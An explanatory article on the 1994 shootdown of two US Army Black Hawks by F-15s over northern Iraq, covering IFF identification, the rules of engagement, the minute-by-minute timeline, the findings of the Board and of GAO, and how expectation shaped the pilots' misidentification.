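# The 1994 Black Hawk shootdown: expectation, misidentification and AI identification cues in air combat

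## How aircraft were identified over northern Iraq in 1994

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The F-15 pilots had mistaken them for Hinds, Soviet-designed attack helicopters that Iraq flew. This was a failure of combat identification, the process of deciding before firing whether a detected object is friendly, hostile or neutral. To identify aircraft, the coalition relied on radio equipment, a radar aircraft, written schedules and procedures, and visual identification by the pilots.

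### The operation and its zones

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi army crushed a Kurdish revolt in northern Iraq, and more than half a million Kurds fled. That April, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 688, demanding that Iraq stop the repression. The United States and twelve other countries then began a relief effort, Operation Provide Comfort. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military's shootdown investigations by the General Accounting Office, an investigative agency of the US Congress, describes two overlapping zones. The coalition barred Iraqi aircraft from a no-fly zone covering all Iraqi airspace north of the 36th parallel. It also barred all Iraqi forces from a smaller security zone for the Kurds within that area.

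American, British, French and Turkish aircraft patrolled northern Iraq. In *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, Major Dawn Eflein quotes the Air Force accident board's account of the three years before the shootdown. Iraqi aircraft probed the no-fly zone, and Iraqi forces aimed fire-control radars at coalition aircraft and shot at them. The coalition bombed missile and gun sites and shot down one Iraqi fighter. Air engagements were still rare, and the coalition had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

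### Who flew, and who directed them

A normal day's flying, called the "mission package", included as many as 30 to 40 fighters and more specialised aircraft. The AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracks and identifies traffic and directs fighters by radio, took off about two hours before the other aeroplanes and circled in Turkish airspace just north of the no-fly zone. A Mission Crew Commander headed its crew, and a Senior Director under him supervised the controllers. The en-route controller handled aircraft on their way to and from the zone, and another controller handled aircraft inside it. A surveillance section tracked and identified traffic that did not belong to the operation.

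F-15s then entered the zone to search it for hostile aircraft with radar and electronic equipment, which the Air Force called "sanitizing" the area. The rules kept all other coalition aircraft out until this search was over. Afterwards, the F-15s circled overhead as cover for the rest of the package.

The AWACS also carried an officer called the Airborne Command Element, a major or lieutenant colonel who represented the operation's commanders but did not control traffic. He reported to a Mission Director on the ground at Incirlik Air Base in Turkey, who reported to the air component's Director of Operations. The chain of command continued through the air component's commander to the commander of the Combined Task Force. GAO found that the Airborne Command Element had the authority to stop fighters from engaging a hostile or unknown aircraft, and an officer in that role had done so about a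 week before the shootdown.

The Army's Black Hawks fitted awkwardly into this chain. They flew from Diyarbakir in Turkey and served the Military Coordination Center at Zakhu, a liaison office in the security zone that dealt with the Iraqi military, relief agencies and Kurdish leaders. They carried supplies and passengers, visited Kurdish villages and stood by for search and rescue. The air component had "tactical control" of them, meaning it could direct their movements locally, but it lacked the fuller authority to command and assign tasks that it held over the fighters and the AWACS. According to Eflein, many people in the operation did not think of the helicopters as part of Provide Comfort. The helicopters were also exempt from the rule that fighters go in first. Leveson, Allen and Storey explain in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that commanders had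 granted the exemption because the helicopters went to Zakhu so often, and that nobody had told the fighter pilots.

### How IFF works

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which one aircraft sends a coded radio query and a friendly aircraft's equipment replies. *Who Goes There* (1993), the Office of Technology Assessment's study of friendly fire for Congress, describes how it works.

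Radar first detects an object and measures its direction and distance. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar beam, then transmits a signal at 1.03 gigahertz. A transponder on the other aircraft receives the signal and broadcasts a reply in all directions at 1.09 gigahertz. The interrogator uses the direction its antenna was pointing to match the reply to a radar contact, and the result appears on the pilot's radar display. The other aircraft's pilot does not need to do anything or know that the exchange is happening.

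The question can take several forms, called modes. In Modes I to III it is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them identifies the mode: 3 microseconds for Mode I, 5 for Mode II and 8 for Mode III. The transponder's reply has two framing pulses with twelve time slots between them, each of which may or may not contain a pulse. This allows 2¹² = 4,096 different replies, though Mode I uses only 32.

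Mode IV works differently because it is encrypted. The question consists of four timing pulses followed by up to 32 pulses of coded data. The transponder uses the coded data to check that the question comes from a friend, and ignores it if not. It answers a valid question with three pulses, sent after one of 16 possible delays. Ground crews or aircrews must load compatible cryptographic codes into both aircraft beforehand.

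| Mode | What a reply tells the questioner | Codes | Security | Use in the no-fly zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | The aircraft is using a general code shared by friendly aircraft | 32 | Not encrypted | One code inside the zone, another outside |
| II | Which individual aircraft it is | 4,096 | Not encrypted | A primary means of identification |
| III | Identity for air traffic control, military or civilian | 4,096 | Not encrypted | None |
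| IV | The aircraft holds a matching cryptographic code | No list of identities; a coded exchange | Encrypted, high confidence | A primary means of identification |

Crews had to change their Mode I code when they crossed the border. Leveson and colleagues give the codes on the day as 42 for Turkey and 52 for the no-fly zone. Black Hawk crews habitually left theirs on the Turkish setting, and nobody had told them it was wrong. The inquiries disagreed about whether that setting explains what the F-15 pilots saw on their displays.

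### What a missing reply means

A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy would have to record or guess one, which is possible with the unencrypted modes but much harder with Mode IV. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since it has many other possible causes. The Office of Technology Assessment describes question-and-answer systems as friend identifiers that cannot positively identify an enemy, so they sort aircraft only into friends and unknowns.

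A friendly aircraft can fail to answer because:

- it carries no transponder, or the transponder has broken down;
- the crew has switched it off (pilots told the office that they did this over Vietnam on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a stray question would make the transponder give them away);
- the crew has set the wrong code, or the cryptographic codes in the two aircraft do not match;
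- a hill stands between the two aircraft, since the signals need a clear line of sight;
- jamming drowns the signal, or so many interrogators are asking at once that the transponder cannot keep up;
- two aircraft close together answer the same question and their replies overlap into something unreadable;
- the fault is in the questioner's own equipment, which may fail to send the question or to display the answer.

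Neutral aircraft may be silent too. How much silence should count therefore depends on which aircraft are likely to be in the area. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 friendly aircraft and two hostile ones are flying there, that one friendly aircraft in ten fails to answer, and that no hostile aircraft ever answers. Ten friendly aircraft and two hostile ones will then be silent, so a silent aircraft is five times as likely to be friendly as hostile. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise argued that where the United States dominates the air, any unidentified aircraft is probably friendly, and a failed interrogation will probably not justify firing. But a pilot who believes there are no friendly aircraft in the area will see silence as close to proof that an aircraft is hostile, even though the equipment is no more reliable.

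How commanders treat an unidentified aircraft also depends on what they are defending. Because an aircraft carrier is so valuable, the US Navy presumed during hostilities that an approaching aircraft was hostile until proven otherwise. Fighter pilots covering a wide area generally presumed an aircraft was not hostile until they had positive evidence that it was. The coalition's rules over northern Iraq followed the second approach.

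### The rules and the order of checks

Rules of engagement are a commander's rules for when forces may use their weapons. The rules for Provide Comfort, which Eflein quotes, directed crews to identify any unknown aircraft "by any means available", and listed visual recognition, comparison with flight plans, electronic interrogation and analysis of the aircraft's track. If these methods did not identify the aircraft, fighters were to intercept it, when feasible, and look at it.

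An F-15 pilot with an unknown radar contact made up to three checks in succession. He first interrogated the contact with his own IFF. He then reported its position to the AWACS controller, who compared it with the AWACS radar and IFF picture and answered in set phrases: "clean there" if the controller saw nothing, "hits there" if he had a radar contact, and "paints there" if he was receiving IFF replies. Only "paints there" suggested a friendly aircraft. If the contact was still unknown, the pilot flew past it at close range to identify its type and nationality by eye. The lead pilot later testified that before shooting he had to establish both that the aircraft were not friendly and that they were "positively hostile".

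A crew could destroy any aircraft it had identified as Iraqi military and north of the 36th parallel, even if the aircraft had not attacked anyone or shown any sign of meaning to. Lawyers call such rules status-based because the target's identity is enough to justify an attack. Eflein considers them close to wartime rules and possibly wrong for the mission. They made the safety of friendly aircraft depend entirely on correct identification. If the rules had required a hostile act, a misidentified helicopter that did nothing hostile would still have been safe. According to Leveson and colleagues, the full rules also said that pilots were supposed to consider difficulties of identification and the possibility that the aircraft carried a defector or a lost crew in distress. They add that briefings had simplified the rules and some pilots did not know of these points.

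Accounts differ on whether the pilots also needed permission to fire. Leveson and colleagues write that the lead pilot should have waited for the Airborne Command Element to approve firing missiles. Eflein states that pilots did not have to obtain clearance from the AWACS. The procedures, as quoted by GAO, support a position between these two, in which pilots had to report and an officer could forbid them to fire.

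### Two documents

That duty appeared in the Airspace Control Order, two volumes of procedures that every aircrew in the operation had to read. The order required crews to report "any unusual circumstances/occurrences" as soon as possible to the Airborne Command Element, or to the AWACS crew if that officer was unavailable. It listed six such circumstances, including any intercept of an unidentified aircraft. The Airborne Command Element would then pass the report to the Mission Director, who would pass it to the Director of Operations. Officials told GAO that the order was meant to slow an encounter down and give the headquarters time to check.

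The Air Tasking Order listed the coalition's flights for the day, with flying times and IFF codes, so that pilots knew which aircraft they might meet. The Black Hawks' schedules changed with the needs of the people they served, so the entry for their flying times read only "as required". Staff copied the order onto a flow sheet that fighter pilots kept on the knee, but left the helicopters off because an entry without times seemed useless. Eflein reports that the order gave no IFF data for the helicopters, whereas GAO, relying on the accident board, refers to Mode II codes that the order specified for them. In either case, the F-15 pilots had no Mode II codes for the Black Hawks on their flow sheets.

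The remaining way to identify helicopters was by radio. Helicopter crews told the AWACS crew when they took off and where they were going, and the AWACS crew was supposed to pass this on to the fighter pilots. The fighter pilots could not easily have asked the helicopter crews directly, because the F-15s used a newer, jam-resistant type of radio that the Black Hawks lacked, and the F-15 pilots' procedures did not direct them to switch to the ordinary setting for Army helicopters.

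### The two helicopters from above

The Black Hawk is a transport helicopter and the Hind is mainly an attack helicopter. Few people who had studied both would confuse them if they had time to look from the side. The Iraqi Hinds were painted desert tan and the Black Hawks dark green. But the Hind's most familiar feature is the pair of stub wings that carry its weapons, and the Black Hawks that flew on 14 April had similar stubs, called sponsons, each carrying a large external fuel tank for extra range. From above and behind, a pilot would see either type as a fuselage with a short projection on each side and something long hanging from each projection.

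The F-15 pilots' training did little to help them tell Black Hawks from Hinds. Leveson and colleagues report that the pilots had studied helicopter photographs that the Army took from the ground, the angle from which soldiers see helicopters. None of the Black Hawk photographs showed the external fuel tanks.

Knowing a helicopter's type was not enough to determine its nationality, so a pilot also needed to see its markings. Other countries in the region flew Hinds, and the lead pilot acknowledged to GAO that the helicopters he saw could have been Syrian or Iranian. The Black Hawks carried American flags on their doors, nose, belly and fuel tanks, mostly places that are hard to see from overhead. After the shootdown, the Army's helicopters in the operation also got white stripes on top, along the rotor blades.

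## The shootdown and what the inquiries established

Eight minutes passed between the F-15s' first radar contact with the Black Hawks and the first missile. AWACS tapes preserve the radar and IFF returns that reached its crew's screens in that time. Investigators had to rely on the lead pilot's testimony for what he saw on his display. Leveson and colleagues report that he forgot to switch on his cockpit recorder and did not make the required call telling the wingman to start his. The wingman recorded a spoken account in his cockpit about 45 minutes after the shootdown.

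Published timelines give nearly the same minutes but different hours, apparently because some use Iraqi time and others Turkish or Greenwich time. The times below are from Stars and Stripes (1994), a US armed forces newspaper that drew on the Accident Investigation Board's report, and The Virginian-Pilot, a Virginia daily. Both put the lead pilot's pass over the helicopters at 11:28 a.m.

### Before the first contact

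The AWACS reached its station over Turkey at 9:45. The two Black Hawks crossed into Iraq at 10:21 and reported to the en-route controller. Their Mode I and Mode II replies appeared on the AWACS screens, and the crew labelled them as friendly helicopters. The returns faded when the helicopters landed at Zakhu, a few minutes after crossing the border.

At Zakhu the helicopter crews picked up American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. They took off at 10:54 for Irbil, a town deep inside the no-fly zone, and reported their destination to the en-route controller, who resumed tracking them. The helicopters were still using the Turkish Mode I code and the en-route radio frequency.

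The F-15s had left Incirlik at 10:35. At 11:15 the lead pilot called the Airborne Command Element, as the procedures required before entering the zone, and asked for any new information. The officer had none to pass on. According to The Virginian-Pilot's timeline, the helicopters had entered mountainous terrain and disappeared from AWACS radar at 11:11. The AWACS computer kept moving their symbols across the screen at their last known speed and direction.

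At 11:20 the F-15 pilots entered the zone, switched to the zone's Mode I code and reported to the zone controller on a frequency the helicopter crews were not using. The controller thought the helicopters had landed again, and a minute later he removed their symbols with the Senior Director's approval. Several people aboard the AWACS knew that two Black Hawks had left Zakhu and headed east, but their screens no longer showed symbols for the helicopters. The F-15 pilots believed they were the first coalition aircraft in the zone that day.

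### From radar contact to missiles

At 11:22 the lead pilot's radar detected something flying low and slowly 40 miles away. He alerted his wingman, locked his radar onto the contact and interrogated it in Mode I. His display did not show the reply that a friendly aircraft in the zone should have given. He reported the position to the AWACS, and the controller answered "clean there". The controller's screen showed nothing at that position because the helicopters were still among the mountains. The answer therefore meant only that the AWACS radar could not detect what the pilots' radar could.

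The lead pilot then tried Mode IV. According to Leveson and colleagues, the friendly symbol appeared for the first second, but the display showed no friendly reply for the remaining four or five seconds.

At about 11:23, seven minutes before the shootdown, the helicopters' IFF replies began to reappear on the AWACS screens, intermittently at first and then more often. At 11:25, with the F-15s about 20 miles from the helicopters, the lead pilot reported the contact a second time, and the controller answered "hits there". Stars and Stripes, citing the Board's report, writes that replays of the AWACS tapes clearly show IFF replies at the reported position, so a controller who had noticed them should have answered "paints there". The pilots therefore knew that the AWACS radar had confirmed their contact, but not that the same screens showed evidence that it was friendly.

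From 11:26 the AWACS received the helicopters' IFF replies continuously, although their radar image remained intermittent. The lead pilot checked Modes I and IV again and reported no reply. The wingman interrogated once in Mode IV and also received no reply.

According to *Tragedy*, a magazine account of the shootdown in The National Interest, the lead pilot sighted the helicopter at 11:27 from seven miles away. He reported one helicopter in sight and told the others to stand by for a visual identification. At his closing speed, he would have covered the seven miles in about 80 seconds.

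The lead pilot passed the helicopters at 11:28 and reported two Hinds, and the controller acknowledged it. According to Leveson and colleagues, he also compared the silhouettes with a book of aircraft pictures and concluded that they were Hinds. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman made his own pass and answered "Tally two". The two men later disagreed about what that meant.

The Board found that during these last two minutes the returns from the fighters and the helicopters were so close together on the AWACS screens that the crew could not have picked out the helicopters. The clearest evidence that the contacts were friendly had therefore been available aboard the AWACS earlier, from 11:26 to 11:28, while the pilots were closing in to look and before they had told anyone that they meant to shoot.

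The F-15s circled back behind the helicopters. The lead pilot told the AWACS that he was engaging, cleared his wingman to shoot and armed his missiles. He interrogated the helicopters in Mode I once more and got no reply. At about 11:30 he fired a radar-guided missile from roughly four nautical miles and destroyed the rear helicopter. The crew of the front helicopter turned and dived. About 20 seconds later the wingman fired a heat-seeking missile and destroyed it too. The helicopter crews had heard none of the conversation between the F-15 pilots and the AWACS.

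### The two visual passes

The visual pass was the last check before the decision to fire, and the only one in which a person looked directly at the helicopters. The lead pilot flew past at 450 knots (about 518 miles per hour), 1,000 feet to the side and 500 feet above. The helicopters were flying at 130 knots, so he overtook them at 320 knots, or about 540 feet per second. He then pulled up and to the right, over the helicopters. According to The National Interest, he did this to stay clear of any forward-firing guns, so he was already treating the helicopters as armed.

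The lead pilot told GAO that his look lasted "between 3 and 4 seconds". In that time he would have gained between 1,600 and 2,200 feet on the helicopters. If the look ended as he drew level, it began about 2,000 to 2,400 feet away, when he was behind and above them. At the closest point he was about 1,100 feet from the nearer helicopter, looking down at about 27 degrees. A flag on the near side would have faced roughly towards him by then, but only for a moment.

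The wingman got an even poorer look at the helicopters. He flew about 1,500 feet above them and told GAO that he had not been as close as the lead pilot and had looked for "between 2 and 3 seconds".

To judge what the pilots could have seen, the Board commissioned a film in which an F-15 approached a Black Hawk at various heights, distances and angles. The Board concluded that the pilots probably could not have made out the markings showing the helicopters' nationality at the speeds, heights and distances of the actual passes. On the type of helicopter, the Board President wrote that the pilots had not recognised the differences between a Black Hawk with fuel tanks and a Hind with weapons, and that neither had received recent, adequate training in visual recognition.

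The lead pilot told GAO that he had assumed the helicopters were Iraqi because they were in the middle of Iraq. He also said that he had seen no Iraqi flag and that the helicopters were not behaving in a hostile way. He could not see their markings on his pass, so the pass could not correct his assumption.

He also said he kept the look short because he was worried about fire from the ground, flying into the ground and a possible threat from other aircraft. He stayed high for as long as he could and dropped down only briefly. Those dangers better explain why the pass was fast than why there was no second one. Operation officials told GAO that nothing about the helicopters called for haste. The wingman said that in hindsight they should have taken another pass, though at the time he had been "comfortable with the decision".

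### The disputed IFF evidence

The helicopters' transponders could answer in three modes. The inquiries established different things about each.

| Mode | What the helicopters sent | What the F-15 pilots reported | What the AWACS received |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | The code for outside the zone | No reply on any attempt | Replies from about 11:23, continuous from 11:26 to 11:28 |
| II | The correct codes | No reply; the lead pilot had briefed the use of Modes I and IV | Replies from about 11:23, continuous from 11:26 to 11:28 |
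| IV | Never established | Lead pilot: a reply of about a second, then none on two further attempts. Wingman: none on one attempt | Not reported |

Modes II and IV were the primary means of identification in the zone, but the lead pilot had said in his preflight briefing that the fighters would use Modes I and IV. This left out Mode II, the only mode in which investigators later confirmed that the helicopters were sending the right code.

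**Mode I.** The Board President attributed the missing Mode I reply to the helicopters' wrong code. This would explain any interrogation in which the F-15's equipment was set to display only replies with the zone's code. An Air Force task force later reviewed the settings the lead pilot had described in his testimony and found that the wrong code could not explain the missing reply on every attempt, because on some of them the equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever its code.

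GAO agreed with the task force and traced the error to the Board's handling of the testimony. On 23 April the lead pilot had described four interrogation attempts, but the Board's report cited only three. One of those three and the omitted fourth used the same settings, which should have shown any reply. The pilot made the fourth attempt when he was closer to the helicopters, while the AWACS was receiving their Mode I and Mode II replies increasingly often. The Board President told GAO that the report had included the attempts the Board was certain of. He added that the pilot's statement on the day of the shootdown differed from his later testimony, which made it hard to determine how many attempts he had made.

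Leveson and colleagues say the task force's finding concerned Mode IV, the encrypted mode, but GAO refers to Modes I and II. The difference matters because a wrong Mode I setting does not affect Mode IV.

The AWACS tapes rule out the simplest explanation for the silence, that the helicopters' transponders were off or dead. They do not prove that a reply reached the F-15s, because the AWACS was far to the north and a mountain can block a signal to one aircraft but not to another.

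On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that his first interrogation had produced a negative reply in Mode I and a positive one in Mode IV. Nine days later he told the Board that the positive reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an "anomaly" in his equipment. If the reply was genuine, he had a correct identification on his display about eight minutes before he fired.

The Board President could not establish why the later Mode IV attempts had failed. In his opinion, which GAO reprinted with its own report, he listed five possible causes and thought that one or more of them was probably responsible:

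- both F-15 pilots had selected the wrong interrogation mode;
- the equipment in both F-15s had processed the replies incorrectly;
- the codes in both helicopters' transponders had been loaded incorrectly;
- the two helicopters, flying close together with the same code, had garbled each other's replies;
- the mountains and the helicopters' low altitude had repeatedly broken the line of sight.

Tests of the equipment narrowed this list only slightly. A few days after the shootdown, technicians found that the lead aircraft could interrogate and display all three modes. The wingman's equipment could interrogate in Mode IV but could not display the Mode IV replies from the test set. Two Air Force laboratories then took the components apart, without recalibrating them, and reported no fault that would have affected their performance. Pilots who had flown the same two F-15s immediately before and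 after the shootdown said they had interrogated other aircraft successfully in Modes I and IV.

The missile, crash or fire had completely destroyed one of the helicopters' two transponders. A Defense Department laboratory concluded that the other had been switched on, but could not tell whether it had been fully working.

The wingman's failed Mode IV check is therefore weak evidence, because his display may have been unable to show a reply. The lead pilot's failed attempts are harder to explain, because his equipment passed its test. The commander of the US Army in Europe objected to the suggestion that both helicopters carried wrongly loaded codes, writing that nothing in the Board's report supported it. The head of US forces in Europe agreed. The Board President's wording was left unchanged, and the objection was attached to the report. The momentary reply also counts against the suggestion,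 because if it was real, at least one helicopter held a matching code. Garbled replies or an interrupted line of sight would better explain a reply that appeared and vanished, but nobody showed that either had happened.

The Board, the task force and GAO did not establish why the lead pilot had no lasting Mode IV reply, why his display stayed blank on the two attempts that should have shown any Mode I or Mode II reply, or how many times he had interrogated the helicopters. An equipment fault, an obstructed signal, or a mistaken memory of the settings or the display could account for the missing replies. Leveson and colleagues caution that the pilots made their later statements while under investigation for negligent homicide, which may have influenced what they said. The lead pilot's display was not recorded, so nobody could check his account against it.

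### The Board's findings and GAO's review

The Secretary of Defense ordered the accident investigation on the day of the shootdown. It replaced a safety investigation that the operation's commander had already started, because more of an accident investigation is released to the public. An Air Force major general presided over the Board, with an Army colonel as his deputy. In 42 days the Board took testimony from 137 witnesses and assembled 25 volumes of evidence. It issued a 60-page summary on 27 May 1994.

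The summary included the Board President's opinion that a chain of events caused the shootdown. He said it began at the top of the operation, where the Combined Task Force had failed to give its component organisations clear guidance. As a result, they did not understand their responsibilities, and nobody fully integrated the Army's helicopter flights with the other air operations. Training in the rules of engagement had been inconsistent, so some aircrews had an over-simplified idea of how to apply them. The AWACS crew's commander had flown only once in the previous three months and was not currently qualified. His controllers were unclear about what support they owed the helicopters and did not tell the F-15 pilots about them. The chain ended when the lead pilot misidentified the helicopters and the wingman did not say that he had been unable to identify them.

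The Board President also wrote that the lead pilot had acted within the rules of engagement when he fired. That statement fits the operation's status-based rules, but it leaves out the duty to report to the Airborne Command Element. This omission was one of three deficiencies that GAO found when it reviewed the investigation in 1997.

The Board had seen the reporting requirement and had evidence that the F-15 pilots had read it. Its senior legal adviser told GAO that the Board had not thought the lapse a significant cause, because the Airborne Command Element knew about the intercept anyway. He added that discipline across the operation had declined so far that making the call "may not have been common practice". Unlike the Board, GAO knew that about a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an Airborne Command Element who called them off an Iraqi aircraft. The air component's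 Director of Operations then told the F-15 detachment's representative at a meeting that the officer's word was final and that crews must follow the order. GAO could not confirm that the wingman, who commanded the squadron, had been at the meeting, but operation officials said the incident and the guidance were well known among the fighter pilots.

GAO's second criticism concerned the authority of the Airborne Command Element. The Board had cited as fact a former air component commander's statement that this officer "had no decision-making authority". That commander had left the post several days before the shootdown. His successor, the Director of Operations and a Mission Director had all given evidence to the contrary, which the Board's report did not include.

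It is less clear whether the Airborne Command Element, the officer on duty, would have used his authority to stop the attack. He testified that after hearing the visual identification he began to think about an Iraqi trap. He did not believe the pilots were committed to an attack, and the speed of the engagement surprised him. GAO therefore wrote that it was difficult to predict whether a direct call from the pilots would have changed the outcome. Such a call would at least have made their intentions clear to him before they fired.

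The third deficiency was the conclusion about the wrong Mode I code. Beyond these three, GAO noted that the Board had not discussed the discipline of F-15 pilots in the operation or the incident pilots' apparent urgency to shoot. The regulation governing the investigation did not require this, but GAO considered both subjects relevant.

| Question | Board, May 1994 | GAO, November 1997 |
|---|---|---|
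| Why did the F-15 pilots see no Mode I reply? | The helicopters were using the wrong code | On some attempts a reply should have appeared whatever the code; cause unknown |
| Did the pilots have to report to the Airborne Command Element? | Not discussed | Yes, and officials had stressed the duty a week earlier |
| Could that officer stop an attack? | No | Yes |
| What caused the shootdown? | A chain of events ending with the misidentification and the wingman's failure to speak up | The same |

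GAO stated that the missing information could have influenced the later disciplinary and corrective actions, but would not have changed the Board's main conclusion that a chain of events ending with the two pilots had caused the shootdown. The Defense Department agreed. GAO maintained this position in testimony in June 1998.

GAO's judgement seems right about the final events before the shootdown. Whatever the electronic equipment did, the lead pilot still mistook Black Hawks for Hinds, and the wingman still did not tell him that he had been unable to identify them. But the error about the code seemed to explain all the missing Mode I replies, and it attributed them to the dead Army helicopter crews. When The Independent covered the report in 1994, it listed the helicopters' IFF setting among the things that had compounded the errors. After the task force showed that the code could not account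 for every failed attempt, some of the missing replies had no known cause.

A later Air Force review, involving more than 120 people across six major commands, included the task force that re-examined the IFF settings. The task force reported in September 1994 that two breakdowns in individual crew performance had contributed to the shootdown: the AWACS crew had not provided an accurate picture of the air traffic, and the F-15 pilots had misidentified their target. It also concluded that the incident did not indicate a larger problem in the Air Force. This diagnosis was narrower than the Board's, which began with the operation's leadership. An official of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, which took part in the disciplinary investigations, told GAO that the shootdown had involved more than 130 separate mistakes.

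### The disciplinary outcome

Military commands investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried one of them, the AWACS Senior Director, and acquitted him. One other officer received nonjudicial punishment, nine received administrative letters and three faced no action. An inquiry officer charged the wingman with negligent homicide and dereliction of duty, but the Air Force dropped the charges after a hearing, and both pilots received letters of reprimand. In August 1995 the Air Force Chief of Staff disqualified the two pilots from aviation service for three years and three members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years. GAO found no evidence that commanders had improperly influenced these proceedings, but could not rule it out because the Defense Department refused to let it interview the officers who had conducted them.

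## Expectation, confirmation bias and the wish to shoot

The inquiries established that the lead pilot mistook two Black Hawks for Hinds. They left open why he became sure of a wrong answer when he could have reported two helicopters of unknown type. There are four main explanations:

- The pilots reasoned soundly from a false expectation. They believed that no friendly aircraft was in the zone, so whatever they found there was probably hostile.
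- The pilots showed confirmation bias, which means seeking, reading or weighing evidence so that it favours what one already believes.
- The pilots wanted to shoot down an enemy, and so fired on weaker evidence than they should have required.
- The pilots could not tell a Black Hawk from a Hind, because their training had not taught them how.

The best-known account, Scott Snook's *Friendly Fire* (2000), combines several of these. Snook, an Army lieutenant colonel with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied the shootdown at the level of individuals, groups and organisations. According to his publisher, Princeton University Press, he was a victim of friendly fire himself. He traced the pilots' mistake to an ambiguous stimulus, a strong expectation and a desire to see an enemy. The combination is plausible, since expectation and desire would have had little influence on what the pilots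 saw if their view of the helicopters had been clear. But the account does not establish how much each factor contributed, which affects both who was at fault and what would have prevented the error.

### What the pilots expected

In testimony that Eflein quotes, the lead pilot said he had not expected to meet any aircraft, friendly or enemy. He said he should not have met friendly aircraft because the written procedures sent the F-15s in first. He also said, "I didn't expect to see any enemy aircraft either", because the AWACS crew had not reported any. Popular accounts tend to say that the pilots expected enemy helicopters, including one from The Human Diver, a diving-training business that uses the shootdown as a lesson in decision-making.

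The lead pilot could still have had a strong expectation about identity. Once his radar had found something, he had to decide which was less unlikely, an Iraqi intruder or a friendly aircraft that nobody had mentioned. The wingman told the Accident Investigation Board that he expected Hinds because the lead pilot had just reported them, and that he saw nothing to contradict the report.

Greitzer and Andrews (2008) give a similar example in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*. A combat pilot who hears that only the enemy is on the north side of a river may fire too early at the first possible target he sees there. They treat this as a bias that training should counter. But if the pilot has good reason to trust the information, he is right to think that a target north of the river is probably hostile. His mistake is that he requires too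 little evidence before he shoots.

### The same look with two expectations

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much an expectation can affect a pilot's judgment even when he reasons without bias. Odds of 19:1 for "hostile" mean that he thinks the target is 19 times as likely to be hostile as friendly, which is a probability of 95%. When he gets new evidence, he applies Bayes' rule and multiplies his odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the target is hostile than if it is friendly.

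Suppose one pilot has heard that no friendly aircraft is present, and another has heard that Army helicopters fly in the area. Their starting odds are based on everything they know before they look, including the unanswered IFF interrogations. Both then briefly see the same thing from above, a helicopter with short wings and something hanging from them. If a Hind is twice as likely as a Black Hawk to look like this, the likelihood ratio is 2.

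| Stage | Pilot who has heard that no friendly aircraft is present | Pilot who has heard that Army helicopters fly there |
|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 19:1 for hostile (95%) | 1:9 (10%) |
| After the brief look | 38:1 (97.4%) | 2:9 (18%) |
| If he also counts a Mode IV reply with a likelihood ratio of 1:20 | 1.9:1 (66%) | 1:90 (1%) |

Both pilots apply the same rule to the same evidence, but the uninformed pilot is 97.4% sure of an enemy while the other thinks it fairly unlikely. Neither pilot is biased, and the uninformed pilot did not reason badly.

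The look raises his confidence only from 95% to 97.4%. Even if it had slightly favoured a Black Hawk, with a likelihood ratio of 1:2, he would still have had odds of 9.5:1 in favour of an enemy, or about 90%. To reach even odds, he would have needed to see something 19 times as likely on a friendly helicopter as on a hostile one, such as an American flag. The operation relied on visual identification to catch errors that the other checks had missed, but a look this weak cannot overturn a strong expectation.

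### Was the expectation reasonable?

The calculation assumes the 19:1 ratio. The pilots had good reason to expect something close to it, because the procedures required them to go in first, their flow sheet listed no helicopters, and the Airborne Command Element had nothing new to tell them when they asked. Eflein concludes that, given their rules and their poor training in recognising friendly aircraft, their mistake "may have been reasonable".

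But she also reports evidence that Iraqi helicopters were very unlikely to be there. None had entered the northern zone since the coalition banned flights in it. The last Iraqi aircraft to cross the 36th parallel had been a jet, 15 months earlier, and the task force's intelligence section had no sign that Hinds were operating in northern Iraq. This should have made the pilots doubt more that the helicopters were Iraqi, because the odds depended on how rare intruders were as well as on how rare unannounced friendly aircraft were.

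Their squadron also had reason to know that the flow sheet was incomplete. Its pilots had earlier met a Russian aircraft that was not on the sheet. They identified it correctly by eye, then learned that the task force's staff had known about the flight but had not passed the information on. According to testimony that Eflein quotes, there was "a lot of screaming and yelling" at meetings afterwards, and people said, "We should know about this stuff before we shoot someone down." The lead pilot testified that an intelligence officer had asked several times for the flight plans of unknown friendly aircraft, including helicopters, and had never received an answer.

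A pilot who took all this into account might have started at odds of 3:1 instead of 19:1. The same brief look would then have left him at 6:1, or about 86%, which is much too uncertain to establish that a target is "positively hostile".

Other pilots in the operation also had something like the second pilot's expectation. The F-16 squadrons trained at low altitude and worried about colliding with helicopters, so they had asked for the helicopters' flight plans and received regular briefings on them. The F-15 squadrons did not get these briefings, and the lead pilot testified that he heard about the briefings only after the shootdown.

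Other people were therefore mostly responsible for the F-15 pilots' false expectation, because they had not told the pilots about the helicopters. Those people were not solely responsible, though, because the squadron had learned from experience that an aircraft missing from the sheet could still be harmless.

### What they could recognise

Poor training is the most charitable of the four explanations, and the Board's findings support it, since neither pilot had received recent, adequate training in visual recognition. But the lead pilot was familiar with Black Hawks. Eflein notes that the pilot had served as an air liaison officer with an Army battalion, had seen many Black Hawks and had parachuted from them. He had never seen one with the side-mounted stubs that carried the external fuel tanks, though, and he said it never occurred to him that these helicopters might be Black Hawks.

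He based his identification on the helicopters' location, their failure to answer his interrogations, their camouflage and their silhouettes. He knew the first two before he looked. The camouflage showed him only that the helicopters were military, because he did not know which colours each side used. To a pilot who knew the colours, the same paint would have been evidence that they were friendly. Training therefore changes the likelihood ratio, because it determines how much a pilot can learn from what he sees.

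The Air Force accepted that its training was inadequate. GAO reports that Air Combat Command replaced its slides and videos with computer-based material, found this inadequate too, and in January 1996 distributed a programme showing aircraft from many angles, in all their configurations and paint schemes. Pilots could then study views missing from the earlier photographs, such as a Black Hawk with fuel tanks seen from above.

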